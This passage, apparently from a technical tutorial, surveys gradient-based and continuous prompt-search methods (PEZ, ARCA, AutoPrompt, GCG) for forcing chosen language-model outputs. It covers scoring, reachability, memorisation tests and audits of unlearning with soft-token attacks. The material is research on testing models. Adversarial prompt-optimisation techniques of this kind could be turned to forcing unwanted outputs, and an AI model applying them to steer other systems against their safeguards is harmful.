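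PEZ, Wen and colleagues' own method, keeps two versions of the prompt, one made of free vectors and one made of the real tokens nearest to them. At each step, it computes the gradient at the real tokens but applies it to the free vectors. It doesn't reset the free vectors to the real tokens, so small steps can add up. Starting from "blue", the free vector moves by $(0.18, 0.18)$ at each step. After four steps it is at $(1.70, 0.70)$, closer to "city" than to "blue", so the prompt changes to "city" and the model answers "Paris". Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

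Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, started from an analogy with image models. Researchers can adjust a random image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it contains a goldfish, and then look at the image to see what the classifier has learned. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted the same for text, and used a penalty to keep the search near real tokens. Roughly, their search maximises

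$$\log p(o \mid u) - \lambda \sum_{i} \min_{v} \lVert u_i - e_v \rVert$$

where $u_i$ is the free vector at position $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a comment, Rumbelow added that the vectors start at the centres of clusters of related tokens, or close to the target, and that the search holds them to length 1 throughout. GPT-2's own embeddings vary in length, but this restriction gave better results. For targets of several tokens the code maximises the average probability of the target tokens, which Rumbelow found takes much longer.

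Rumbelow and Watkins's work is best known for a side effect. When they looked for the real tokens nearest to their cluster centres, the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Most looked like stray text from websites and game logs that had rarely appeared in the model's training data. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they reported that these tokens seemed closer to everything than any other tokens were. Commenters identified this as hubness, a tendency in spaces with many dimensions for a few points to be near neighbours of many others. Any method that maps to the nearest token can run into this problem, so it makes sense to ban the 141 strings on their list when working with GPT-2.

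SODA, the search that Skapars and colleagues built for exact recovery, is also a continuous relaxation.

### The range of methods in 2026

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) collects 17 search methods in one open-source toolbox. Some use gradients to choose token swaps, and some optimize a continuous relaxation of the prompt. Others use no gradients and instead try changes and keep the ones that help, so they also work on models without white-box access. The toolbox separates the search method from the model and the score, so a tester can replace one method with another without rewriting the rest.

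Researchers ran 14 of the methods on four open models, gave every run the same compute limit, and ranked the methods by their best scores. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, and GBDA and PEZ were in the group just above it. The top two were small modifications of GCG, a descendant of AutoPrompt that considers token swaps at all positions at once. One carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and the other changes how it draws its candidates.

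One method that replaces the gradient with random numbers but keeps the exact check did about as well as GCG. This suggests that GCG's success comes mostly from the exact check, and that the gradient matters less than its central place in the algorithm implies. The result may not carry over to a GPT-2 capital-city test, because Ben-Tov and Sharif used longer targets and much larger models. Running the same search with a random shortlist of the same size would easily test this. If the random version reaches "Paris" just as often, the gradient is contributing nothing.

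### Choosing the settings

Published settings are a reasonable place to start. The GBDA row lists the settings Jones and colleagues used when they compared GBDA with ARCA.

| Method | Starting point | Exact checks per update | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoPrompt* | blank markers | 10 to 100 | varies by task |
| ARCA | random tokens | 32, with 32 gradients | up to 50 passes over the prompt |
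| GBDA | random table | none | 200 steps, 8 copies at once |
| PEZ | embeddings of random real tokens | none | 3,000 steps (for image prompts) |

The prompt length should match the known prompt, since a solution is guaranteed only at that length. There may be no solution at a shorter length, and although there are probably many at a longer one, the tester should confirm at least one by padding the known prompt and running it. Extra length also brings diminishing returns. *AutoPrompt* did only slightly better with seven tokens than with five. Wen and colleagues, who searched for prompts that describe a picture, found that longer prompts always improved the score being optimised, but that about 16 tokens worked best when a separate image generator used the prompts.

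Jones and colleagues set $k = 32$ for ARCA because that was the most they could reliably fit in memory. With a small model, a tester can measure how large $k$ needs to be. For each of the 15 tuning countries and each of the four open positions, the tester starts from a random prompt and tries all 50,257 tokens once, which takes about three million short runs in total. The tester then checks how far down the gradient's ranking the first real improvement comes. If it is usually within the top 30, $k = 32$ is enough. If it is often around 400th, the search will stall for lack of candidates, and a larger $k$ will help more than extra passes.

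Restarts protect against bad luck in the starting tokens. If a single run succeeds with probability $r$, then at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - r)^n$. For $r = 0.3$ and five runs, that is 83%. The formula overestimates the success rate on a real test set, where the search succeeds on the first run for some countries and fails every time for others. Jones and colleagues ran each search five times with different random seeds, which is a sensible minimum.

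The simplest rule is to stop the search as soon as greedy decoding gives the target. This rule is right for measuring a method's speed, but it tends to return prompts that only just work. When two answers are almost tied, rounding errors can change which one the model outputs. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this was why the same prompt gave different outputs on repeated runs. A tester who wants to study the prompts afterwards can let the search continue until the target's probability passes one half. Runs that never reach the target need a limit, such as 50 passes over the prompt.

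Comparing methods by number of steps is misleading because their steps take very different amounts of computation. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. One ARCA update with 32 gradients and 32 checks is then equivalent to about 128 forward passes, one *AutoPrompt* update with 32 checks to about 35, and one PEZ step to 3. ARCA can still finish first if it needs fewer updates, and Jones and colleagues found it consistently much faster in practice. The fairest comparison gives each method the same fixed amount of computation per country, to be used for any mix of candidates, passes and restarts.

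A run that never succeeds makes 6,400 exact checks (4 open positions × 50 passes × 32 candidates). The 35 final countries in the fifty-country test set need 350 runs, with two targets per country and five restarts per target. ARCA never took more than a minute per run on a single graphics processor with models of up to 6 billion parameters. At that rate, the whole test takes less than six hours.

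### Signs of a stuck search

The clearest sign that a search is stuck is a full pass over the prompt in which no token changes. If the search takes its gradient at the current tokens and rejects bad swaps, the next pass will be identical, because the same prompt gives the same gradient and the same shortlist. Only a restart or a larger $k$ can help. ARCA draws new random tokens each time, so another pass or two may still find an improvement. A search that accepts bad swaps gets stuck less obviously, by cycling through the same few prompts. A program can detect this by keeping a list of the prompts it has visited.

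A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck even when its estimate is accurate. Suppose the target is "Paris", every position is open, and the search has reached "The currency of Japan is". Changing "currency" to "capital" leads to Tokyo, and changing "Japan" to "France" leads to the euro. Making both changes leads to Paris, but either one alone may do little to make Paris more likely, so the search can stay at this prompt even with $k$ set to the whole vocabulary. Beam search helps a little because it can keep a weaker prompt for another round.

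With continuous relaxations, the tester should log two scores at every step, one for the free vectors and one for the tokens they convert to. If the vector score keeps improving while the token score stays flat, the search is relying on vectors that don't match real tokens, and a lower temperature or a stronger distance penalty may move them closer. If the nearest tokens never change, the steps are too small. If they change but keep landing on the same few odd strings, hubness is the likely cause.

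In a factual recall task, the tester already has a prompt that works and can use it for one more check. The tester starts the search from "The river of France is", one token away from the known solution, and lets it change only "river". If the search fails to produce "Paris", the tester can try all 50,257 tokens in that position. "Capital" will be among the tokens that work, and its rank by gradient shows whether the shortlist was too short or the program has a bug.

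## Scoring whether the target output was forced

The standard test of whether a prompt forces the target output is an exact match under greedy decoding. If the target is "Paris", the prompt fails when "Paris" is only the model's second most likely output.

The tester should turn the prompt into text, tokenize it again and run the result. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the run failed. This check is necessary because a search can place the tokens "cap" and "ital" side by side, but the tokenizer encodes the text "capital" as one token, so anyone who types the prompt gives the model a different input.

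### From single runs to a success rate

Let $S_{tr}$ be 1 if run $r$ on target $t$ ends in an exact match and 0 if it doesn't. With $T$ targets and $R$ runs for each, the two usual measures are

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{TR}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{r=1}^{R} S_{tr}, \qquad \text{normalised rate} = \frac{1}{|U|\,R}\sum_{t \in U}\sum_{r=1}^{R} S_{tr}$$

where $U$ is the set of targets that at least one run of at least one method reached.

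Two different methods can both have a success rate of 60%. One might solve the same 60% of countries on every run and never solve the rest. Another might solve any country with probability 0.6, in which case five runs would almost always produce at least one successful prompt. Testers should also report the share of targets with at least one success.

The normalised rate leaves out targets that may have no solution, but it depends on which methods are compared. Adding a stronger method brings harder targets into $U$ and lowers the other methods' rates. The normalised rate can also be high when all the methods together reached few targets. In Jones and colleagues' test on three-token phrases with GPT-2, GBDA's normalised rate was 4% but its ordinary rate was below 1%. Both rates count the same successes, but the normalised rate divides them by the number of targets in $U$ and the ordinary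 rate by the number of all phrases, so $U$ contains at most about a quarter of the phrases. ARCA's normalised rate of 58% therefore corresponds to an ordinary rate of roughly 15% or less.

The success rate for true capitals doesn't need normalising because each capital has a known solution. All 35 countries in the final test therefore belong in the denominator, even if every method fails. For false targets, the tester should give both rates and the size of $U$.

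### What the target's probability adds

A target probability above one half guarantees an exact match, because every target token then has more than half the probability at its step, so no other token can be as likely. At exactly one half, a tie is possible.

When the target's probability is below one half, the result depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Greedy decoding chooses "Paris" at 0.3 if the other 0.7 is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, but not if "Lyon" has 0.4. A two-token target can fail even when it is the most probable two-token text. Suppose its first token has a probability of 0.45 and its second is then certain, while another first token has a probability of 0.55 but no continuation above 0.2. The target's total probability is 0.45 and any text starting with the other token has at most 0.11, but greedy decoding still chooses the other token first.

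Recording the probabilities of the target and the runner-up for every run is useful because success or failure alone doesn't show how close the result was. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods and ranked them twice, by the best score each reached and by whether the model's answers did what the search was meant to achieve. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, so the score is a reasonable way to compare methods when exact matches are rare, although it can't replace the exact match as the test of a single prompt.

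### The senators experiment

Jones and colleagues' test on politicians' names illustrates the uses and limits of these measures. They searched for prompts that GPT-2 large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) would complete with the name of each of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. They ran each method five times per name, from different random starting points, and did not allow the prompt to share any tokens with the name.

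In a second version, the prompt could contain only lowercase tokens, because many of the nonsensical prompts were lists of capitalised words. These are the success rates, averaged over prompt lengths:

| Method | GPT-2, any token | GPT-2, lowercase | GPT-J, any token | GPT-J, lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| GBDA | 5% or less | 5% or less | 5% or less | 5% or less |

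The lowercase rule excludes useful clues such as "Florida" and "Senate". On GPT-2, it reduced AutoPrompt's successes by almost half and ARCA's by about a quarter, so the harder version showed a clearer difference between the two methods. If all methods score above 90%, a tester should tighten the rules before concluding that they are equally good.

Both leading methods did worse on GPT-J than on GPT-2 large, although GPT-J is newer and eight times the size. If the success rate measured what a model had learned about senators, GPT-J should have scored at least as well. The drop probably means that it was harder to find prompts that worked on GPT-J.

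The prompts themselves are a mixture of facts, outdated facts and errors. All of these come from GPT-2:

| Prompt | Completion | Status in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban Florida senator | Marco Rubio | true |
| swing Maine senator | Angus King | true |
| Florida governor | Rick Scott | outdated: Scott left that office in January 2019 |
| Senate judiciary Chairman | Chuck Grassley | outdated, though Grassley returned to the post in 2025 |
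| football Cincinnati coach | Tommy Tuberville | outdated: Tuberville left the team in 2016 |
| Oklahoma Senator | John Cornyn | false: Cornyn represents Texas |
| Kansas Treasurer | John Kennedy | false: Kennedy was treasurer of Louisiana |
| Maine lawmakers Speaker | Thom Tillis | false: Tillis was speaker in North Carolina |

As a test of recall, GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" correctly, because OpenAI built its training text from links posted up to December 2017, when Scott was still governor. Jones and colleagues call the outdated completions temporal errors, which they are for someone using the model in 2022.

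The last two false completions have the right office but the wrong state. "Treasurer" may have been enough to suggest Kennedy, with "Kansas" having little or no effect. Another prompt, "signing retired astronaut", led to Mark Kelly, who was an astronaut but didn't win a Senate seat until 2020. GPT-2 could not have learned that he was a senator, but the search could still reach his name through his earlier career.

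Exact match gives every prompt in the table a score of 1. Jones and colleagues printed selected examples and did not count how many fell into each group, so the 72% can't be divided into facts and errors. To separate them, a tester has to judge whether the output of each successful prompt was correct as of a fixed date, preferably the end of the model's training data.

### How many outputs short prompts can reach

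The senators' success rates would mean more with a base rate, a measure of how often a search can force an arbitrary output. *What's the Magic Word?* provides one, using the idea of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system. An output $y$ is reachable from a text $x_0$ with $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens, placed before $x_0$, makes the model produce $y$ under greedy decoding. Write $R^k(x_0)$ for the set of all such outputs. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if

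$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\right] \le \epsilon$$

so $\epsilon$ is the largest share of targets that may be out of reach.

The researchers searched in stages. For prompts of one to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeping the best. If that failed, they ran GCG with 4, 6, 8 and finally 10 tokens. The targets were single tokens, and the texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens in the main test. With at most ten added tokens, the search reached these shares:

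| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| a token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is based on 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. There were 616 random targets.

A false capital is probably closer to the second row than the third. After "The capital of France is", a model is likely to give "Rome" a higher probability than most of its vocabulary, because the next word is usually the name of a city. A search can usually force likely tokens such as "Rome", and it can force "Paris" almost every time.

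These base rates may be too high for a test that bans the answer from the prompt. The search procedures in *What's the Magic Word?* can use any token in the vocabulary, including the target, so some successes may come from copying the target from the prompt. But the searches could change only the text before a fixed passage, which is harder than writing the whole prompt freely, as in the senators experiment.

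Even with those reservations, a high success rate on one-word targets mainly shows that the optimiser, the program that searches for the prompt, can find one of possibly very many working prompts. It provides little evidence about the model.

*GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found much less control with ordinary requests, which asked language models for text of a given formality and image models for a given number of objects. SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, could reliably cover only 57% of the formality scale, even with five examples in the first request and four rounds of feedback. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best of four image models had a median error of about 3.5. The two results are compatible because an optimised string of odd tokens can often force an output that a plain request can't. Any claim that an output is reachable should therefore state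 which inputs were allowed.

Whether a search can reach the target also depends on the starting text. *Controllable AI* (2026) keeps an outcome only if the user can reach it from a large enough share of starting contexts. For capitals, a tester could choose one target, such as "Rome", fix each of the 35 country names in the prompt in turn, and count how often the search still reaches the target.

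### When the search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, so search results give only a lower bound on the reachable set. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this work, pairs them with theoretical results that bound the set from above. The main one, also from *What's the Magic Word?*, gives a condition under which no prompt of $k$ tokens can make an attention layer produce a chosen set of output vectors. Because it applies only to a single layer, a tester can't use it to determine whether a whole model could answer "Rome".

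Some tokens can never be a model's top prediction, whatever the prompt. A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of its last internal vector $h$ with a vector $w_v$ for that token, in some models with a constant added. Suppose there is no constant and the vector $w_c$ for a token $c$ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Then the logit of $c$ is the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) checked many public models for such tokens. It found them in only 13 translation models, and all of the tokens were rare and noisy. The fifty-country test avoids this problem because every false target is another country's true capital, which the model has already produced.

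A token that can rank first for some prompt may still be unreachable under a particular search's rules. With "France" fixed and four open positions, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible prompts before any bans, and perhaps none of them makes "Rome" rank first.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style models can produce any output from some input, but it doesn't establish whether that input can be a prompt made of tokens. The proof relies on each layer adding its result to its own input. Such a layer computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales the input to a standard size, so the second term stays within a fixed range however large $x$ is. Getting a chosen output $y$ requires an $x$ that equals $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. But this $x$ can be any vector, whereas a GPT-2 prompt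 has to use the 50,257 vectors that belong to real tokens.

The gap between free vectors and real tokens is still useful for diagnosis. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for 20 tokens that would make a model answer in German by moving its internal activity towards a chosen pattern. It then replaced the tokens with 20 free vectors and optimised those for 150 steps. On 30 prompts, the free vectors produced German 97% of the time with Gemma-2-2B and 93% with Qwen3-1.7B, well above the results with real tokens. Doubling the pattern's strength lowered the Qwen3-1.7B rate to 70%, because the model often returned nothing.

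A tester can do the same with "Rome" by replacing the four open tokens with free vectors:

- If the free vectors fail too, the target may be impossible under these rules, or the settings of the continuous search may be wrong. Running it on "Paris" helps to tell which, because a solution is certain there.
- If they succeed, the model can produce "Rome" with "France" in place. Either no real tokens do the job or the token search missed them.

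Only an exhaustive search can separate the last two possibilities. With two open positions, it takes about 2.5 billion runs, or three days at ten thousand runs a second, which is practical for a few targets on a small model. The tester then knows every working prompt and can measure how often the optimiser finds one when it exists. This rate is the closest available estimate of how much to trust the optimiser's failure to find a prompt with four open positions, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

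Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Cheng and colleagues proved that if outcomes fall into $N$ groups, then

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1 - p)}\right)$$

random inputs are enough to find every group that has a probability of at least $p$, with confidence $1 - \delta$. Suppose a tester tries 128,000 random prompts and never gets "Rome". With two groups ("Rome" and everything else) and 95% confidence, the formula says that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts work. Out of $6 \times 10^{18}$, that still allows some 180 trillion working prompts. Sampling can show that working prompts are rare, but a search method exists to find rare prompts.

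### A scoring sheet

The sheet below covers the 35 final countries in the fifty-country test, with one true and one false target per country and five runs per target. The tester should first rerun the 35 known prompts, because a software update or a changed setting can alter the model's answers, and a solution would then no longer be guaranteed to exist.

| Measure | Random prompts | Random shortlist | Method under test |
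|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes allowed per run | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| True targets: matching runs | __ / 175 | __ / 175 | __ / 175 |
| True targets: countries with a match | __ / 35 | __ / 35 | __ / 35 |
| False targets: matching runs | __ / 175 | __ / 175 | __ / 175 |
| False targets: countries with a match | __ / 35 | __ / 35 | __ / 35 |
| False targets: normalised rate, with size of $U$ | __ % of __ | __ % of __ | __ % of __ |
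| Matches with target probability above 0.5 | __ | __ | __ |
| Median forward passes to a match | __ | __ | __ |

The first baseline draws whole prompts at random and tests each one. The second runs the token-swap search but chooses the shortlist at random instead of using the gradient. Both must use the same bans and keep the same country fixed.

The limit is 25,600 forward passes, the number a full ARCA run uses at its published settings. That allows about 730 updates of AutoPrompt, 800 of the random shortlist or 25,600 random prompts. A method that gets stuck early should restart within the same run until it reaches the limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that some of their methods stopped after less than a tenth of the allowed computation, which makes a low rank hard to interpret.

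If random prompts often reach the targets, the test is too easy, and the tester should ban more tokens or open fewer positions. If the random shortlist does about as well as the method under test, the gradient is adding little to the search.

With only 35 countries, the tester should compare two methods on the countries where exactly one of them succeeds. Suppose method A reaches nine targets that B misses, B reaches two that A misses, and they agree on the other 24. If the methods were equally good, each of the 11 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. A split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen about 1% of the time, so a ten-to-one result in A's favor would be reasonable evidence that A is better.

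## Testing whether the answer was stored in the model or supplied by the search

A search can find a prompt that produces "Paris" even if the model never learned that Paris is the capital of France. Suppose a model has learned no geography and answers every prompt with one of the 35 capitals in the final test, picked at random. With "France" fixed, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible prompts, and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ of them would produce "Paris", so any competent search would find one.

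Success is stronger evidence that the model stored the answers when the same tokens have to work for every country in a relation, with only the country's name changing. In a model with no stored answers, the best of all four-token prompts would get about 18 of the 35 countries right by luck, so luck would not explain a score of 30. On countries that the search didn't use, the same prompt would be right one time in 35.

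But a shared prompt can also exploit common answers. If half the facts in a relation have the same answer, tokens that push the model towards it will score well on new facts too, whether or not the model has stored any of them. This possibility changed how researchers interpreted the best-known result in this area.

### The AutoPrompt result

The researchers behind *AutoPrompt* collected up to 1,000 separate facts for each LAMA relation and used them to find five or seven trigger tokens for the whole relation to share. They tested the prompts on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks, and counted how often its first choice was correct:

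| Prompt | Correct on LAMA |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% |
| Best single prompt from text mining and paraphrasing | 34.1% |
| Several such prompts combined | 39.6% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.9% |
| AutoPrompt, seven tokens | 43.3% |

The two middle rows come from *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which interpreted the higher scores as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows. *AutoPrompt* used the same reasoning to conclude that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

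*AutoPrompt* also presented prompting as safer than the usual method of training a small classifier on the model's internal values, because such a classifier can learn the task itself. But AutoPrompt used training data to choose its trigger tokens too, and the paper lists as a limitation that its prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

### The reply: learning or recalling

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first raised the score further. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the trigger tokens with free vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and adjusts them by gradient steps to minimise

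$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_r} \log p(a \mid s, u_1, \dots, u_m)$$

where $D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$, each with a subject $s$ and an answer $a$. The model's weights stay fixed. When the vectors started from the embeddings of the hand-written prompt, OptiPrompt reached 48.6% on LAMA, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's published prompts in the same evaluation.

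They then tested whether BERT had really stored that many more facts, starting with a check that used no language model. A program that always gave a relation's most common training answer scored 17.3% on LAMA, because some relations have one very common answer. For example, 72% of the places in the continent relation are in Antarctica, and 60% of the people in the native-language relation speak French. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, which raised the score on the "member of" relation from 2.2% to 59.6%.

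A second check tested whether prompts pick up these patterns. Zhong and colleagues gave BERT random weights, which removed everything it had learned, and ran the searches again. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt still scored 19.9%, and all of those correct answers must have come from the training facts. AutoPrompt scored zero. When only the embeddings were random, AutoPrompt averaged about 4%, mostly by giving the most common answer in a few relations.

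AutoPrompt's zero on the random model is less reassuring than it looks, since such a model may simply be hard to steer. On the normal BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that gave the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held, which includes "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test, despite the ban on answer tokens. Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

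Finally, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counted as easy if the word-based classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings did so after training on the same facts. All other facts counted as hard.

| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
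| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over hand-written prompts was 11.1 percentage points on all facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, a little over a fifth as large. OptiPrompt's advantage fell by about half, from 17.5 points to 8.7. The original claim that BERT stored more facts than hand-written prompts retrieved was probably right, but the first estimate of how many more was far too high.

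These fractions are rough. BERT surely stores some of the easy facts too, since hand-written prompts, which weren't fitted to the training facts, got 41.5% of them right. Leaving them out therefore discards some real recall. Counting only the hard facts also penalises any prompt that overuses a common answer. For the positions that athletes play, for example, AutoPrompt got every easy fact right and every hard one wrong.

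Unlike most relations, the capital relation has no common answer to exploit, because each place has its own capital, and optimised prompts brought no gain. On its 702 facts, the hand-written prompt scored 62.1%, OptiPrompt 61.3% and AutoPrompt 59.7%. With random embeddings, OptiPrompt still got 11.8% of the capitals right, probably by copying from the subject, since the list includes items such as Sarajevo Canton, whose capital is Sarajevo. BERT uses the same embeddings for input and output words, so copying works even when those embeddings are random. Zhong and colleagues' split counts only two of the 702 facts as easy, so most of the facts open to copying are in the hard group. The fifty-country test avoids this problem by dropping countries that share most of their name with their capital.

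### Is the prompt shorter than the output?

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that needs no training facts. They wanted a way to tell whether a model has memorised a passage, for use in copyright disputes among other things. If a short prompt produces a long passage exactly, the prompt had no room for the passage, so most of it must have come from the model. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

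$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the target and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt from which greedy decoding produces it. They count the target as memorised if the ratio is above 1.

The procedure for estimating $x^*$ starts by running GCG with a five-token prompt. After a success it runs GCG again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

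For "To be or not to be, that is the question.", which is 12 tokens long, Schwarzschild and colleagues found a four-token prompt. The ratio is $12/4 = 3$, well above the threshold. Now suppose that the shortest working prompt for 12 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary has 15 tokens. The ratio is $12/15 = 0.8$, so the string doesn't count as memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the target.

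That check was almost certain to pass, though. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many 12-token strings as shorter prompts, and greedy decoding gives each prompt only one output. So at most about one random 12-token string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, whatever the model has learned.

Ordinary text is a better check, because a model can predict much of it without having seen it. Schwarzschild and colleagues again found no ratio above 1 for sentences from news articles published after their models were trained. With Pythia-1.4b, famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% passed the test. When ChatGPT reworded the quotations, the average fell to 0.68, but 11% still passed. Few of the reworded versions are likely to have been in the training text, so some of the 11% may be false positives, unless ChatGPT left most of the original wording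 in place.

The test can't be used on one-token facts. The target "Paris" has length 1, so a ratio above 1 would require a prompt with no tokens. Every capital in the fifty-country test would fail, even if the model had stored it. A whole sentence is long enough to pass, but it might pass even if it is false. The tokens "France Rome capital" might be enough to produce "The capital of France is Rome", because most of that sentence is predictable from the keywords, and the ratio would then be 2. A sentence's ratio is informative only when compared with the ratios of similar sentences that the model cannot have stored.

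### Later work on the controls

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) base their objection to the prompt-length test on that comparison. Using Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a target-to-prompt ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, a ratio of 1.05. The model can't have memorised Brunson's remark, because he made it years after the model was trained.

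The Brunson prompt contains several words from the remark, including "possible" and "scenario". The four-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet*, "urgesTOBE quote!", also contains words from its target. The compression ratio does not limit such overlap, and Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each target token that the prompt reuses.

Their counterexample depends on a looser definition of success. They found that in 11 of 16 runs the released code accepted prompts that then failed under greedy decoding, so they instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. Under that threshold, the whole 23-token remark can have a probability as low as 9%, so greedy decoding might not produce it. The Brunson result is still a good reason not to trust a ratio just above 1.

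Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to score matched texts that the model has never seen and to count a text as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. If $N$ unseen texts serve as controls, a candidate $c$ gets

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } c}{N + 1}$$

and a small value is evidence of memorisation. They tried this on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public. Given 50 tokens of context, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training text. The matching rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. *Obliviate* (2025), which presents a method for removing memorised text, had already made a smaller comparison of this sort. After removal, the compression ratios of the opening sentences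 of *Harry Potter* were close to those of newly invented sentences.

Such controls matter even more for free vectors, because the counting argument that limits how much information real tokens can carry doesn't apply to them. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained one input vector per text and recovered up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose from it, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. A vector with that capacity can easily store the name of a capital.

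Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed how this misleads auditors. Unlearning means making a model forget part of its training data, and some researchers had used free vectors to show that supposedly forgotten facts were still there. Chen and colleagues counted how many vectors they needed to make Llama 2 give facts about invented authors:

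| Version of Llama 2 | Average number of vectors |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 |
| Trained on them, then made to forget (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The vectors drew out the "forgotten" facts as easily from a model that had never learned them, and the differences were not statistically significant. The attack therefore provides no evidence about what a model has stored. A single vector could also make a model output 150 random characters. Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts made of real tokens might suit such audits better because they are weaker.

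Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns from training examples, in bits. Just before training on each example, record how many bits the correct answer costs, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Then add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost after training:

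$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

If 100 facts take 400 bits to encode during training, and each new fact takes 3 bits afterwards, then training has absorbed 400 − (100 × 3) = 100 bits that help with new facts. With random answers, the result is close to zero because nothing learned from one example helps with the next. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for changes to a model's weights, but the same calculation works for the vectors in a trained prompt. A large gain in accuracy for few absorbed bits would suggest that the prompt is drawing out information the model already had.

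### A procedure for the fifty-country test

The search can use the 15 tuning countries, and the test can use the 35 final countries. A single prompt, with three tokens before the country's name and one after, has to work for all of them.

The hand-written prompt "The capital of X is" already gets the right answer for all 35 countries, because the filter required it. A good score on them shows that the found prompt works for new countries, but it can't uncover facts that the hand-written prompt missed. To test *AutoPrompt*'s claim, the tester should also score the countries that failed the filter because the model gave a wrong answer to the hand-written prompts. If the found prompt gets some of these right, the model may have stored more facts than the hand-written prompts retrieved.

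Four controls help to rule out other explanations:

1. **Untrained model.** Give the same model random weights and repeat the search and the scoring. Then do it again with only the embeddings randomised.
2. **Shuffled answers.** Return to the trained model, pair each of the 15 search countries with another's capital and repeat the search. Score the result on the true capitals of the other countries.
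3. **Held-out relation.** Put the relation in the prompt as a fixed word, as in "France capital", and search for tokens that work for both capitals and official languages. Then change the word to "currency" and score the currencies, leaving out countries that use the euro.
4. **Random targets.** Search for a prompt for one country at a time, with a random word from the vocabulary as the target instead of the capital. Keep the bans and the computing limit the same.

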